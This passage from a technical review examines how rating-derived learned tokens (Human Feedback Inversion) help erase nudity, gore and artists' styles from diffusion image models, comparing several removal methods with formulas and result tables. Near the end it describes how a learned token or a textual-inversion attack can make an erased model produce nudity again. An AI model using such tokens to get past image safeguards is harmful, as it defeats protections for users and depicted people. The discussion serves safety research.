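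Gal and colleagues found that an embedding far from those of real words can reproduce the pictures more exactly but works less well in new sentences. Splitting the concept across two or three new words made it harder to edit and brought no real gain in likeness. When they learned an embedding for a sculpture from sets of one to 25 photographs, about five worked best. Larger sets pushed the embedding away from those of real words with little improvement.

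Kim and colleagues also chose a single token. In early trials, several tokens seemed to reproduce the pictures better but did more damage to unrelated images when used for removal. They did not limit themselves to five pictures, though. The sculpture is a poor guide to how many are needed here, because extra photographs of a single object add little except new backgrounds, whereas a category like nudity needs varied examples.

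Ratings enter through the choice of pictures. Ideally, the token would be the one whose pictures get the highest scores on average:

$$v^* = \arg\max_v\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta(x|v)}\left[r(x)\right].$$

Here $p_\theta(x|v)$ is the probability that the model produces picture $x$ when the prompt contains $v$. Solving this directly would mean generating and scoring fresh pictures every time $v$ changed. Kim and colleagues instead reuse the pictures they already have, which came from prompts with the concept name $c$, and minimise a reward-weighted likelihood:

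$$v^* = \arg\min_v\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta(x|c)}\left[-r(x)\,\log p_\theta(x|v)\right].$$

The term $\log p_\theta(x|v)$ is larger when the new word makes picture $x$ more likely, and $r(x)$ weights each picture. A diffusion model does not give this probability directly, so in practice the squared noise error replaces it. The second formula takes less compute, but the two can have different solutions, because the first could lead to a kind of picture that scores higher than any of the original 1,000, while the second can only favour some of those 1,000 over others.

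The weighted likelihood also comes from Lee and colleagues, who used it to change the model's weights and encourage good pictures. Kim and colleagues keep the model's weights fixed, change only the embedding, and give the bad pictures the most influence. When Lee and colleagues trained on human-rated pictures alone, FID, a standard measure of distance from real photographs (lower is better), rose from 13.97 to 26.59. They had to mix in other images to bring it down to 16.76. Searching for a token can't damage the model in this way because the weights don't change, although removing the concept afterwards still can.

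Another of their problems does carry over to HFI. Their fine-tuned model sometimes produced garish colours, and they suspected that highly rated training pictures happened to have such colours. Weighting by reward reinforces whatever the high-scoring pictures share, including features no rater cared about. In HFI, a pose or a kind of lighting common among the top pictures could become part of the token, and the developer would remove it along with the harm.

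Kim and colleagues apply the weights by sampling. They keep the 50 pictures with the highest scores and draw from them in proportion to their scores. They describe this as equivalent to the weighted formula. That is true on average if both cover the same pictures, but the sampling leaves out the other 950, so the pictures that people found acceptable have no direct influence on the token. In their pseudocode, the average covers only pictures that people rated, so the top 50 would come from a painter's 200 rated pictures rather than from all 1,000. In the main text, the reward model scores all 1,000, which is probably what they did.

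### Scores without a zero point

Sampling in proportion to score causes a difficulty for the concepts that people ranked. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores. Adding 1 to every score leaves each probability and the whole loss unchanged, so training cannot tell the two sets of scores apart. The sampling weights do change. Three pictures with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get

$$\tfrac{2}{3} = 67\%, \qquad \tfrac{1}{3} = 33\%, \qquad 0\%$$

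of the draws. With 1 added, the scores are 3, 2 and 1, and the shares become 50%, 33% and 17%. Nothing in the ratings favours one set of shares over the other. Subtracting 1 from the original scores gives the last picture a negative weight, which is impossible for a probability. In the weighted formula, a negative weight would push the token away from that picture.

The constant in a trained network's output is partly random. The final layer usually adds a fixed number to the output, and this number cancels out of every comparison, so training on the ratings leaves it near its random starting value.

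Adding a constant to every score does not change which 50 pictures rank highest, only how evenly the software draws from them. If the 50 scores are spread evenly between 3 and 4, each picture gets between 1.7% and 2.3% of the draws, so the weighting has little effect and the ratings mainly determine which pictures are selected. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shares range from zero to 4%.

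Kim and colleagues do not say how they set the constant or handle negative scores, and neither detail is clear from the material they had released by August 2024. The description of their code repository, *Safeguard with Human Feedback Inversion*, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, has a work-in-progress notice from that month, with the annotation data and rating interface still to come. It links to a general-purpose script for textual inversion. Their project page, *safeguard hfi*, shows code only for the removal step.

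One easy repair is to weight each picture by $e^{r(x)}$ and divide by the total, so that any constant added to the scores cancels. The three pictures above would then get 67%, 24% and 9% of the draws. The nudity token does not need this repair, because its reward model learned from labels of 0 and 1, which fix the scale. The problem affects bleeding and the painters, the concepts for which Kim and colleagues thought written guidelines were least adequate.

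### How much of the token still comes from words

Kim and colleagues offer HFI for concepts that are hard to express in text, yet text shapes the token at nearly every stage. The prompts contain the concept's name or wording close to it. Raters follow a written guideline that defines nudity, or rank images according to a written question. The reward model receives images only as CLIP representations, and CLIP learned to represent images by matching them with captions, so a visual difference that captions rarely mention may be only weakly represented in the reward model's input.

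The search for the token also starts from a word: "nude" for nudity, "bleeding" for bleeding and "artist" for all three painters. Textual inversion adjusts an embedding in small steps, so the result can depend on the starting word. Kim and colleagues noticed that the token may fail to capture the concept when the step size is small, presumably because it has not moved far enough. They do not report how far the final nudity token is from "nude", or what happens if the search starts from a neutral word such as "photo". Without this information, we can't tell how much the learned token still reflects its starting word.

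The case of the painters is somewhat reassuring because the word "artist" carries no particular information about Van Gogh, so whatever the token represents of his style must have come from the pictures. But those pictures were generated from prompts with his name in them. HFI still relies on words to produce the pictures people see, and then uses their ratings to determine which of those pictures count.

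### Other vectors learned from ratings

Fitting a text embedding to people's moral judgments of pictures predates HFI. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022) used this method in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* to build Q16, a classifier for finding offensive images in large datasets. Q16 is named after a question on a standard form for documenting datasets, which asks whether anything in the data might be offensive, insulting or threatening.

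Their ratings came from an existing collection of 2,941 photographs that 2,716 people had judged from immoral to moral. Schramowski and colleagues treated an average rating below 2.5 as inappropriate and one above 3.5 as acceptable, and left out everything between. This gave them 962 bad and 712 good pictures. They began with two sentences, "This image is about something positive" and the same with "negative", and had CLIP encode both. Then they froze CLIP and adjusted the two encoded sentences, $z_1$ and $z_2$, so that each picture would lie closer to the right one. The predicted probability of class $k$ is

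$$\hat{y}_k = \frac{e^{\cos(E(x),\,z_k)}}{e^{\cos(E(x),\,z_1)} + e^{\cos(E(x),\,z_2)}},$$

where $E(x)$ is CLIP's vector for the picture. Training raises the probability of the class that people's ratings indicate.

This allows a rare direct comparison between words and ratings. With the handwritten sentences, the classifier did about as well as older image models trained on all the ratings, which were right roughly 80% of the time. After training on 60 rated pictures it passed 90%, and with the full set of about 1,500 it reached 96.3% on pictures it had not seen. Two choices both favored ratings. "Something negative" is a very crude description, and a more careful one might have narrowed the gap. Leaving out the middling pictures also removed the cases on which people are most likely to disagree. Even so, adjusting the words with ratings made the same model sort pictures much more as people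 did.

Q16 learned to flag more than most people would call offensive. When Schramowski and colleagues ran it on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, it flagged 40,501 of them. These included swastikas and scenes of torture, but also 797 pictures of gas masks, 554 of ticks and 397 of spiders. The researchers had deliberately set it to flag too much rather than too little, and they warn that it may mainly reflect the moral outlook of the people who rated the photographs. The spider pictures also suggest that a vector trained on moral ratings can pick up dislike or fear.

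Q16 learns from both good and bad pictures, whereas HFI's search uses only high-scoring ones. But a vector that distinguishes two classes may be useless for generating either. Gal and colleagues tested an earlier method that learned new words by discrimination, and it produced badly corrupted pictures. They point out that remembering that a particular mug is black and white may be enough to recognise it. HFI needs a token that can make the model draw the concept, because Kim and colleagues' strongest removal method has the model generate examples to unlearn.

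A vector used only in the negative slot doesn't need to depict anything, so *ReNeg* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trains the negative embedding on the images generated with it, rather than on pictures of bad things. The embedding starts as that of the empty caption and is placed in the negative slot while the model generates images for 10,000 ordinary prompts. Training adjusts only the embedding, to raise the images' scores from HPSv2.1, an existing reward model trained on people's preferences between images.

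Reward models trained on finished pictures cannot judge half-noisy ones well. Li and colleagues therefore run most of a 30-step generation, stop at a random point in the last part, and jump straight to an estimate of the finished picture:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\tilde{\epsilon}}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}.$$

In this formula, $x_t$ is the unfinished picture, $\tilde{\epsilon}$ is the noise prediction after guidance, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ measures how much of the noise has been removed so far. The reward model scores $\hat{x}_0$, and the software works backward from that score through this one step to find which change in the embedding would have raised the score.

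*Preference Score Distillation* (2026), a paper on generating three-dimensional objects, contains an analysis of what such training aims for. To move a picture towards a higher reward $R$, the noise prediction should shift against the direction in which the reward rises, from $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, p_+)$ to $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, p_+) - k\nabla R$ for some positive number $k$. The program removes the predicted noise, so taking something out of the prediction leaves more of it in the picture. Setting this equal to the formula for negative prompts and solving for the negative term gives

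$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, p_-) = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, p_+) + \frac{k}{w}\nabla R.$$

The right-hand side contains the user's prompt, $p_+$, so the best negative embedding depends on that prompt. Li and colleagues give the example of "cartoonish", which is a good negative prompt for someone who wants a photograph but a bad one for someone who wants a cartoon. They also tune a separate embedding for each prompt, which works better than sharing one across all prompts.

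Li and colleagues found that the shared embedding beat both the empty caption and handwritten negative prompts on tests of human preference. It also worked in other image and video models that use the same text encoder. These results are evidence that a search guided by ratings can beat a written list of faults like "low resolution" and "distorted". But their reward measures how good a picture looks in general, so the results do not show that the method would capture what people find harmful.

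A developer could try ReNeg on a harm by training against HFI's reward model with the sign reversed, so that pictures score well when people would not object to them. This would optimise the output after suppression, which is what the developer cares about. But it would rely much more heavily than HFI does on a reward model built from a few hundred ratings, because training could drift towards pictures that score well only through the model's errors. HFI's token is at least tied to 50 actual pictures, which a developer can look through before using the token.

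## How does a learned token stop a model from producing what people object to?

A learned token has no effect until a removal method uses it. Kim and colleagues tried their token, $v^*$, in six existing methods that normally take a word and in a seventh that they designed. Three of the seven act every time the model makes a picture, while the other four change the model's weights once, before release. This difference matters more for a token than for a word, because users type words like "naked" but never type $v^*$.

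### Steering away from the token during generation

The simplest option is to put $v^*$ in the negative slot. The developer's software does this for every request, whatever the user typed, so the user doesn't need to know the token exists. Kim and colleagues point out that negative prompting is crude, since it can leave artifacts and change the picture's content far more than necessary.

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) introduced a more selective method, known as SLD. It keeps the ordinary guidance and subtracts a separate term:

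$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \tilde{\epsilon}_{\text{CFG}} - \mu \odot \left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c_s) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing)\right].$$

Here $\tilde{\epsilon}_{\text{CFG}}$ is the usual guided prediction and $c_s$ is the encoded concept, either a word or $v^*$. The bracket is the change the concept makes to the prediction. The factor $\mu$ holds a separate strength for every number in the prediction, and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. Most of these strengths are zero, so the method corrects only the parts of the picture where the concept has a large effect. *SEGA* (2023) uses the same formula with a different rule for choosing $\mu$. Both methods need a third prediction at every step, which raises time and memory by half. In most of Kim and colleagues' experiments, both methods altered harmless pictures less than negative prompting did, but also removed less of the concept.

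Such methods may need better control over when and how strongly they correct a picture more than they need a better definition of the harm. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) argues that they use one fixed "unsafe condition" for too many purposes: specifying what to avoid, detecting whether it is present, setting the direction of the correction and determining when it stops. This works badly when harmful and harmless content are mixed, as in a request for an underwear advertisement. The paper describes a method that keeps SLD's condition but decides at each step whether and how strongly to correct the picture. On one set of adversarial nudity prompts, the share that still produced nudity fell from 48% to 9%. Replacing the words in the condition with $v^*$ would still leave the condition fixed.

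All three methods have another weakness, which is that anyone who downloads an open model can delete the code that steers it, as Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) note in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. Developers who publish their model's weights therefore want to remove what people object to by changing the weights themselves.

### Rewriting how the model reads a word

Two methods edit the cross-attention layers, where the prompt influences the picture. Each layer multiplies an encoded word by one weight matrix to get a key and by another to get a value. Each patch of the picture has a query, and the better that query matches a word's key, the more of that word's value the patch receives.

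*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023), or UCE, rewrites the key and value matrices so that the target word produces what some harmless word used to produce. If $W_0$ is the original matrix, the new matrix $W$ minimises

$$\sum_{f} \lVert W c_f - W_0 c_r \rVert^2 + \sum_{p} \lVert W c_p - W_0 c_p \rVert^2,$$

where $c_f$ is a concept to forget, $c_r$ its replacement, and $c_p$ a concept to preserve. A formula gives the answer directly, without any training. To remove a painter, Kim and colleagues used "art" as the replacement and preserved the names of 1,733 other artists. For nudity they used an empty text as the replacement and preserved nothing in particular.

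*Forget-Me-Not* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains the network to give the target word no attention. Its loss is the sum of the squared attention that the patches give to that word, and 35 training steps, or about 30 seconds, can be enough. For concepts that have no name or no clear description, the paper offers textual inversion as an optional first step, and found that it helped the model identify the concept more precisely. *Forget-Me-Not* therefore used a learned token for concept removal before HFI did, but learned it from reference pictures that nobody had rated.

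### Fine-tuning on the model's own pictures

Gandikota and colleagues' method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), trains the model to do permanently what a negative prompt does temporarily. A frozen copy of the original model, with weights $\theta_0$, supplies the target:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t, \varnothing) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t, \varnothing)\right].$$

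The number $\eta$ sets how strongly the target pushes away from the concept $c$. The model being trained generates the half-finished pictures $x_t$ from a prompt containing $c$, so the developer needs only a word and doesn't have to collect images. Training takes 1,000 steps. Afterwards, a user who types the word gets roughly the picture that steering away from it would have produced.

Kim and colleagues built their own method, Safe self-Distillation Diffusion (SDD), on the same idea, with a different target and a different source of pictures. With the learned token, its loss is

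$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDD}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_t \sim p_{\bar\theta}(x_t|v^*),\,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, v^*) - \mathrm{sg}\left(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing)\right) \rVert^2\right].$$

The student, which is the model being trained, has weights $\theta$. The teacher, a second copy of the model, has weights $\bar\theta$ and generates the pictures. The target is the student's own prediction with an empty caption, called the unconditional prediction. The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ ("stop-gradient") means that the target is treated as fixed, so each training step moves the prediction with $v^*$ towards the target, not the reverse.

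With an unconditional target, the developer does not have to choose a replacement. Kim and colleagues give the example of removing the colour red. A red apple can become a green one, but "red" by itself has no obvious substitute, and neither does nudity. Guidance also multiplies the difference between the captioned and uncaptioned predictions, so once the two are equal for $v^*$, it has no effect at any strength.

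ESD's target goes further and pushes the picture towards the opposite of the concept. *All but One* (2023) reports that ESD tends to turn erased concepts into unrelated ones. It also reports that both ESD and an earlier version of SDD distort the layout of pictures before they erase the concept well, so even the gentler target does some damage.

The unconditional prediction has a weakness of its own, because it continues whatever is already visible in the half-finished picture. If a naked body has formed by then, a prediction with no caption will largely complete it. The teacher should help with this. After each training step, its weights move slightly towards the student's:

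$$\bar\theta \leftarrow m\bar\theta + (1-m)\theta.$$

With $m = 0.99$, for example, the teacher moves 1% of the way toward the student at each update, so one erratic update hardly affects it. Because the teacher gradually loses the concept too, the pictures it generates from $v^*$ show what training has not yet removed, and the student trains on them. ESD also generates new pictures during training, but it computes its target from a fixed model. After 1,500 steps, Kim and colleagues keep the teacher as the finished model.

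Training mostly uses pictures that are about half noise, where a caption tends to change the prediction most. In early trials, focusing on nearly finished pictures damaged the model, and focusing on very noisy ones removed less of the concept.

The token also affects which images the student is trained on. Many of the pictures the teacher generated from the words "Vincent van Gogh" were portraits of the man, while those it generated from the learned token showed more of his style. For Afremov, the name mostly produced landscapes, while the token brought out his colours and brushstrokes. A method that unlearns whatever the teacher generates will waste some of its training if the word is ambiguous. Vague words for harms may cause the same problem, but Kim and colleagues show this comparison only for painters.

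### Why should forgetting the token affect ordinary prompts?

Removal by fine-tuning or cross-attention edits is useful only if it carries over to prompts written in ordinary words. The SDD loss constrains what the model does when the prompt contains $v^*$, which no user will type. A model could satisfy the loss by ignoring $v^*$ and still draw everything it used to draw for "a naked man".

A closed-form edit makes the problem easy to see. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* includes a simple version with no list of preserved concepts and only a general penalty, $\lambda$, on changing the matrix. For a single target $c_f$, the effect on any other encoded word $x$ works out as

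$$Wx = W_0 x + \frac{c_f \cdot x}{\lVert c_f \rVert^2 + \lambda}\; W_0 (c_r - c_f).$$

The edit affects other words only through the overlap $c_f \cdot x$. Suppose $c_f$ encodes $v^*$, $x$ encodes "naked", $\lambda$ is small, and the overlap is 30% of $\lVert c_f \rVert^2$. Then "naked" shifts about 30% as much as $v^*$ does. If the overlap is zero, "naked" does not change, even if "naked" and $v^*$ produce identical pictures. This could easily happen with a learned token, since Gal and colleagues found that the embeddings that reproduce pictures best can lie far from those of real words.

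Fine-tuning can affect ordinary prompts in another way, through the weights that form the queries in a cross-attention layer. These weights process the picture in the same way whatever the user typed. SDD adjusts the layers while the model processes half-formed pictures of the objectionable thing. Some of the adjustment may therefore weaken the model's response to the visual features themselves, though the loss doesn't guarantee this. Any such weakening would affect every prompt that leads to those features.

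Kim and colleagues' results suggest this explanation but do not prove it. Among the existing methods, ESD benefited most from the token. With UCE, the token made removal worse for all three painters, and a classifier still recognised Afremov's style in 93% of pictures, compared with 45% when the edit targeted his name. For nudity, however, the token reduced the share of unsafe pictures after UCE. The test prompts may explain the difference. The painter prompts contained the painter's name, so editing the name changed a word in the prompt. The nudity prompts had the form "Japan body" and contained neither "nudity" nor $v^*$, so editing the word "nudity" had no such advantage.

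Another possible explanation is the list of preserved concepts. When removing painters, UCE had to keep 1,733 artists' names unchanged. If "Leonid Afremov" has a similar encoding to some of them, protecting them would also have protected his name from an edit aimed at $v^*$. UCE had no such list for nudity. Neither explanation fits *Forget-Me-Not* well, because the token slightly improved its removal of all three painters and made its removal of nudity worse.

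Gandikota and colleagues describe cross-attention as a gateway for the prompt, and found that retraining it removes Van Gogh's style mainly when the prompt names him. Retraining the other layers also removed aspects of his style from other artists' work. They therefore recommend retraining the other layers to remove nudity, which a model can draw without being asked. Kim and colleagues' SDD removed more nudity than ESD when both trained only the cross-attention layers, even though Gandikota and colleagues' reasoning implies that SDD should carry over poorly to prompts that don't name nudity. Kim and colleagues suspect that ESD was limited by its target rather than by the choice of layers.

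A fairly simple way to test this directly would be to remove $v^*$ from one copy of a model by fine-tuning and from another by a closed-form edit, then measure how far each copy's predictions shift on ordinary prompts, some close in meaning to the harm and some unrelated. Kim and colleagues do not report such a measurement.

All their experiments used Stable Diffusion v1.4, and some of the methods suit newer models better than others. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes UCE as applicable to any model whose cross-attention uses linear projections. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) found that ESD, as published, is incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, which generates images by a different procedure.

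### Training on pairs of pictures

One way to avoid the difficulty is to train on pictures and leave the token out. In *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, Park, Yun and colleagues (2024) argue that prompt-based methods make a model act as if it didn't understand an unsafe request, though it can still draw the unsafe thing. Someone who finds an unusual wording can still get the model to draw it. But training a model to forget a picture of a naked woman in a forest would also damage its ability to draw women and forests.

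Their method, DUO, therefore pairs each unsafe picture with a safe version of it. The model first draws a picture from a word like "naked". The software then adds noise to the picture until only its coarse layout remains, and removes the noise while steering away from "naked" and towards "dressed". The two versions share a pose and background and differ mainly in the clothes.

Training then treats the safe version, $x^+$, as preferred to the unsafe one, $x^-$. For each picture, let

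$$\Delta(x) = \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t) \rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t) \rVert^2$$

measure how much worse the new model predicts the noise than the original did. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\bigl(-\beta\left[\Delta(x^+) - \Delta(x^-)\right]\bigr),$$

which falls as the model gets worse at the unsafe picture relative to the safe one. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the model's own errors in place of a separate reward model. A small $\beta$ means that the gap between the two errors must grow large before the loss becomes small, so the model moves further from the original. Park and colleagues add a second term that keeps its predictions for pure noise unchanged. They leave the cross-attention layers alone so that the removal depends as little as possible on the prompt.

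DUO blocked nearly 90% of attempts to produce nudity across several kinds of attack. Violence was harder to block. Park and colleagues had to split it into blood, suffering, guns and horror, train on each separately and merge the results, and even then more attacks succeeded than for nudity.

This preference optimisation uses no human preferences. The unsafe picture in each pair is generated from a word, and the edited picture is treated as better without anyone comparing the two. A developer could use people's judgments instead by keeping only pairs in which raters object to the unsafe picture and accept the edited one. This would preserve a contrast that HFI loses when it learns its token from the 50 highest-scoring pictures, but it would require ratings of the edited pictures, which HFI doesn't need.

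Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that DUO's loss works poorly in models trained to finish a picture in two to eight steps. In such models, the error in predicting noise can be a poor guide to the finished picture, so the team instead compares the model's estimates of that picture at neighbouring steps. They report effective removal after about 15 minutes of training on one graphics card. SDD also works by matching noise predictions, so it may have the same problem.

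### A learned embedding where words no longer work

Shin and colleagues compared word lists with learned embeddings on models they had fine-tuned with DUO. They added two guidance methods, SLD and SAFREE. SAFREE adjusts the words of a prompt whose embeddings come too close to a set of unsafe words. The table gives the results at $\beta = 1000$. "Safe" is the share of outputs that an automatic classifier passed, and "similarity" measures how close each picture is to the one that the original, unprotected model produces from the same prompt.

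| Guidance added to the fine-tuned model | Nudity: safe | Nudity: similarity | Violence: safe | Violence: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| SLD with words | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| SLD with embedding | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| SAFREE with words | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| SAFREE with embedding | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.68 |

For nudity, the words added nothing in SLD and made SAFREE slightly worse, while the embedding blocked almost everything. Shin and colleagues conclude that a model tuned to ignore the words still responds to other vectors that lead to the harm, and that inversion can find them. Their title calls written guidance "ineffective", which is too strong for violence, where the words helped considerably at this setting. At $\beta = 2000$ with SLD, they raised the share of safe outputs from 0.19 to 0.58.

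The embedding also lowered similarity, which for nudity with SLD fell from 0.74 with words to 0.63 with the embedding. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a picture that no longer shows a naked body has to differ from one that did. But stronger fine-tuning can provide some of the same safety. At $\beta = 500$, DUO with no guidance reached 93% safe at a similarity of 0.70. The more lightly tuned model at $\beta = 2000$, with SLD and the embedding, reached 94% at 0.71. With 95 test prompts, the two safety rates differ by one picture. The embedding showed a clearer advantage by reaching 99%, which DUO alone did not do at any of the four settings.

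As with nudity, a detector rather than people selected the pictures for the violence embedding. Shin and colleagues used prompts whose pictures the Q16 classifier nearly always flags, and they also used Q16 to score the results. Q16 was trained on people's moral ratings of photographs, so the embedding depends indirectly on human judgment, but nobody rated the pictures themselves.

### Scoring the picture as it forms

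Another way to do without a token is to judge each picture while the model is making it. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, estimate the finished picture $\hat{x}_0$ at each step and give it a safety score $g$. They then shift the encoded prompt $c$ in whichever direction would raise the score:

$$c \leftarrow c + \rho\,\nabla_c\, g(\hat{x}_0),$$

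where $\rho$ sets the size of the shift. Sakurai and colleagues' 2026 method, which compares the estimated picture with the word "nudity", works in much the same way.

The method can use any score that a program can compute from a picture. For nudity, Na and colleagues use the negative of NudeNet's confidence that the picture shows exposed body parts. For violence, they use CLIP to measure how far the picture is from a written description. The method also worked on newer models. On FLUX, the share of adversarial violence prompts that gave safe pictures rose from 11% to 70% at the strongest setting, though similarity to the original pictures fell to 0.60.

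A developer could replace these scores with HFI's reward model, again with the sign reversed, and skip textual inversion. Scores learned from rankings have no fixed zero point, but that would matter little here. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the direction in which the score rises, so the shift would be the same. The constant would affect only the threshold Na and colleagues use to decide whether a picture needs correcting. They did not try a score learned from ratings of the model's own outputs.

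The score depends on the picture being formed, so a costume drama and a pornographic scene could get different corrections, whereas a token represents the same thing for every request. But the software has to work backwards through the image model to find each shift. For a batch of four pictures, Na and colleagues' method needed 45 gigabytes of memory and took 24 to 51 seconds, depending on the settings. The unprotected model needed 8 gigabytes and took 16 seconds, while SLD needed 13.5 gigabytes and took 23 seconds. Lowering the numerical precision of Na and colleagues' method halved its memory use and cut its time by about a third.

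A token requires far fewer resources to use. Once learned, it works with any method that accepts a word, and the developer no longer needs the ratings, the reward model or the offensive pictures. It can also work across related models. Shin and colleagues learned a nudity embedding on the model tuned at $\beta = 500$ and reused it on the model tuned at $\beta = 2000$. With SLD, 91% of the second model's outputs were safe, compared with 94% when the embedding was learned on that model. A model with a different text encoder would need a new token.

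A developer who publishes the token also takes a risk. HFI can remove a harm only if $v^*$ makes the model draw it, so the token can also be used as a prompt for that harm. Park and colleagues tested DUO against an attack that uses textual inversion to learn such a token from unsafe pictures and puts it in front of ordinary prompts. Shin and colleagues learned an embedding on a model that was supposed to have unlearned nudity, and it still produced a harmful picture when they used it in the original Stable Diffusion v1.4, which anyone can download.

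## Does the learned token work better than the concept's name, and is that due to the ratings?

In most of Kim and colleagues' experiments, the learned token removed more of the target than the concept's name did. They tested only Stable Diffusion v1.4, a model from 2022, so the results are dated. The experiments still seem to be the only direct comparison between a token learned from ratings and a word in the same removal methods.

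### What happened when the token replaced the word

For nudity, Kim and colleagues generated 5,000 pictures from prompts like "Japan body", using the names of 50 countries with large economies. They scored every picture with NudeNet's classifier and its detector. The classifier estimates how likely the whole picture is to be unsafe, and they counted pictures that scored above 0.7. The detector finds particular body parts, and they counted pictures with exposed genitals, anus, buttocks or female breasts. In each removal method, they replaced the word "nudity" with the token and changed no other settings.

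The table converts the reported percentages into numbers of pictures out of 5,000. The unprotected model produced 3,709 unsafe pictures, and 1,607 with exposed body parts.

| Method | Unsafe, word | Unsafe, token | Exposed, word | Exposed, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt | 1,534 | 257 | 193 | 238 |
| SLD | 2,904 | 2,149 | 492 | 779 |
| SEGA | 3,386 | 2,821 | 658 | 976 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 2,575 | 3,066 | 1,389 | 1,736 |
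| UCE | 1,615 | 738 | 368 | 466 |
| ESD, cross-attention layers | 716 | 209 | 149 | 165 |
| ESD, other layers, weaker | 565 | 121 | 100 | 58 |
| ESD, other layers, stronger | 222 | 40 | 24 | 23 |
| SDD | 139 | 14 | 30 | 16 |

SDD, the researchers' own removal method, left 2.78% of pictures unsafe when it used the concept's name and 0.28% when it used the learned token. That is a tenfold reduction, but using the name had already eliminated 96% of the unsafe pictures. The choice of removal method mattered far more than the choice between name and token.

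For bleeding, they used the "shocking" prompts from I2P, a benchmark of prompts from real users, and scored the pictures with the Q16 classifier. With SDD, the classifier flagged 30.8% of pictures when the word was used and 23.4% when the token was used. These percentages fit one picture for each of the 856 prompts, which would mean 264 flagged pictures with the word and 200 with the token. The token also did better with five of the other six methods, and *Forget-Me-Not* was again the exception.

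For the painters, they generated 1,000 pictures per artist from prompts such as "a painting of a violin in the style of Edward Hopper". A version of CLIP then assigned each picture to one of ten painters. With SDD, using the learned token instead of the artist's name lowered the average share assigned to the target artist from 23.6% to 12.7%. Nearly all of the drop came from Hopper (40.4% to 19.8%) and Van Gogh (20.6% to 9.5%). Afremov's share went from 9.9% to 8.8%, but random assignment among ten painters would give 10%, so the token had almost no room to improve on the name.

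Across seven methods and three painters, using the token instead of the name lowered recognition in 16 of 21 comparisons. Three of the five failures were with UCE, where recognition doubled for Afremov and rose from 66.4% to 77.3% for Van Gogh and from 51.5% to 72.5% for Hopper. These failures may be weak evidence about how well the token represents a style, because the test prompts contained the painters' names, which favoured editing the name.

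A method can also remove Van Gogh's style by no longer producing paintings at all, so Kim and colleagues counted how many pictures looked like photographs. With SDD, the average share of photographs was 24.9% using the name and 12.0% using the token. With the negative prompt, however, using the token reduced recognition of Afremov from 92.8% to zero but raised the share of photographs from 2.0% to 30.4%.

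The nudity token had no consistent effect on ordinary pictures. On 10,000 everyday captions, FID, which measures distance from real photographs, improved in five of the nine settings and got worse in four.

### Why exposed bodies could increase while "unsafe" pictures fell

In six of the nine nudity settings, the token raised the number of pictures with exposed body parts, but in five of those six, the number of unsafe pictures fell. With SLD, the share of pictures with exposed body parts rose from 9.84% to 15.58%, while the share of unsafe pictures fell from 58.08% to 42.98%.

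The word and the token differ in more than strength. Kim and colleagues ran ESD at two strengths, so the word at the stronger setting can be compared with the token at the weaker one. The two damaged ordinary pictures about equally, with FIDs of 18.5 and 18.4. The token left fewer pictures that the classifier labelled unsafe (121, compared with 222 for the word) but more in which the detector found exposed parts (58, compared with 24).

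Raters also counted partly covered bodies in a sexual context as "nudity", which could explain part of this. A token learned from such pictures would presumably represent not only bare skin but also poses and revealing clothes, which the classifier can respond to but the detector ignores.

But a wider notion does not by itself explain why exposure went up. The raters' guideline counted every visible breast or genital as nudity, so their category contained the narrow one. Perhaps a single vector covering more kinds of picture suppresses each kind less. The reward model may also have favoured suggestive pictures over explicit ones, because both labels counted as 1 in its training. Kim and colleagues don't report how many of the 50 pictures behind the token showed exposed bodies, which would help settle this.

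Some of the increase may also come from a mismatch in definitions. The detector counts bare buttocks, which the guideline mentions only under partly covered bodies and not in its list of exposed parts, so raters might have accepted some of the extra pictures. A breakdown by body part would show how many, but the published results give only totals.

The difference may also have nothing to do with the ratings. Any token found by search might act differently from a word in these methods, and Kim and colleagues tested a token learned without ratings only in SDD, where exposure fell.

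### How much of the gain came from the ratings

For that comparison, they learned a second token the same way from a random selection of the model's pictures, with as many pictures as for the rated token but no weights. They report the results as differences from HFI, so the middle row of this table comes from adding those differences to the HFI figures.

| What SDD removed | Unsafe pictures | Pictures with exposed parts | FID |
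|---|---|---|---|
| The word "nudity" | 139 | 30 | 17.4 |
| Token learned without ratings | 101 | 18 | 18.6 |
| Token learned with ratings | 14 | 16 | 17.0 |

Replacing the concept's name with an unrated token reduced the number of unsafe pictures by 38, and adding the ratings reduced it by another 87. The ratings therefore account for 1.74 percentage points of the 2.50-point reduction, or about 70%.

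The ratings made almost no difference to exposed body parts. The token learned without ratings already removed 12 of the 14 pictures, which left only two for the ratings to affect, too few to draw a conclusion from. Still, the result fits the idea that ratings mainly broaden the concept beyond bare skin.

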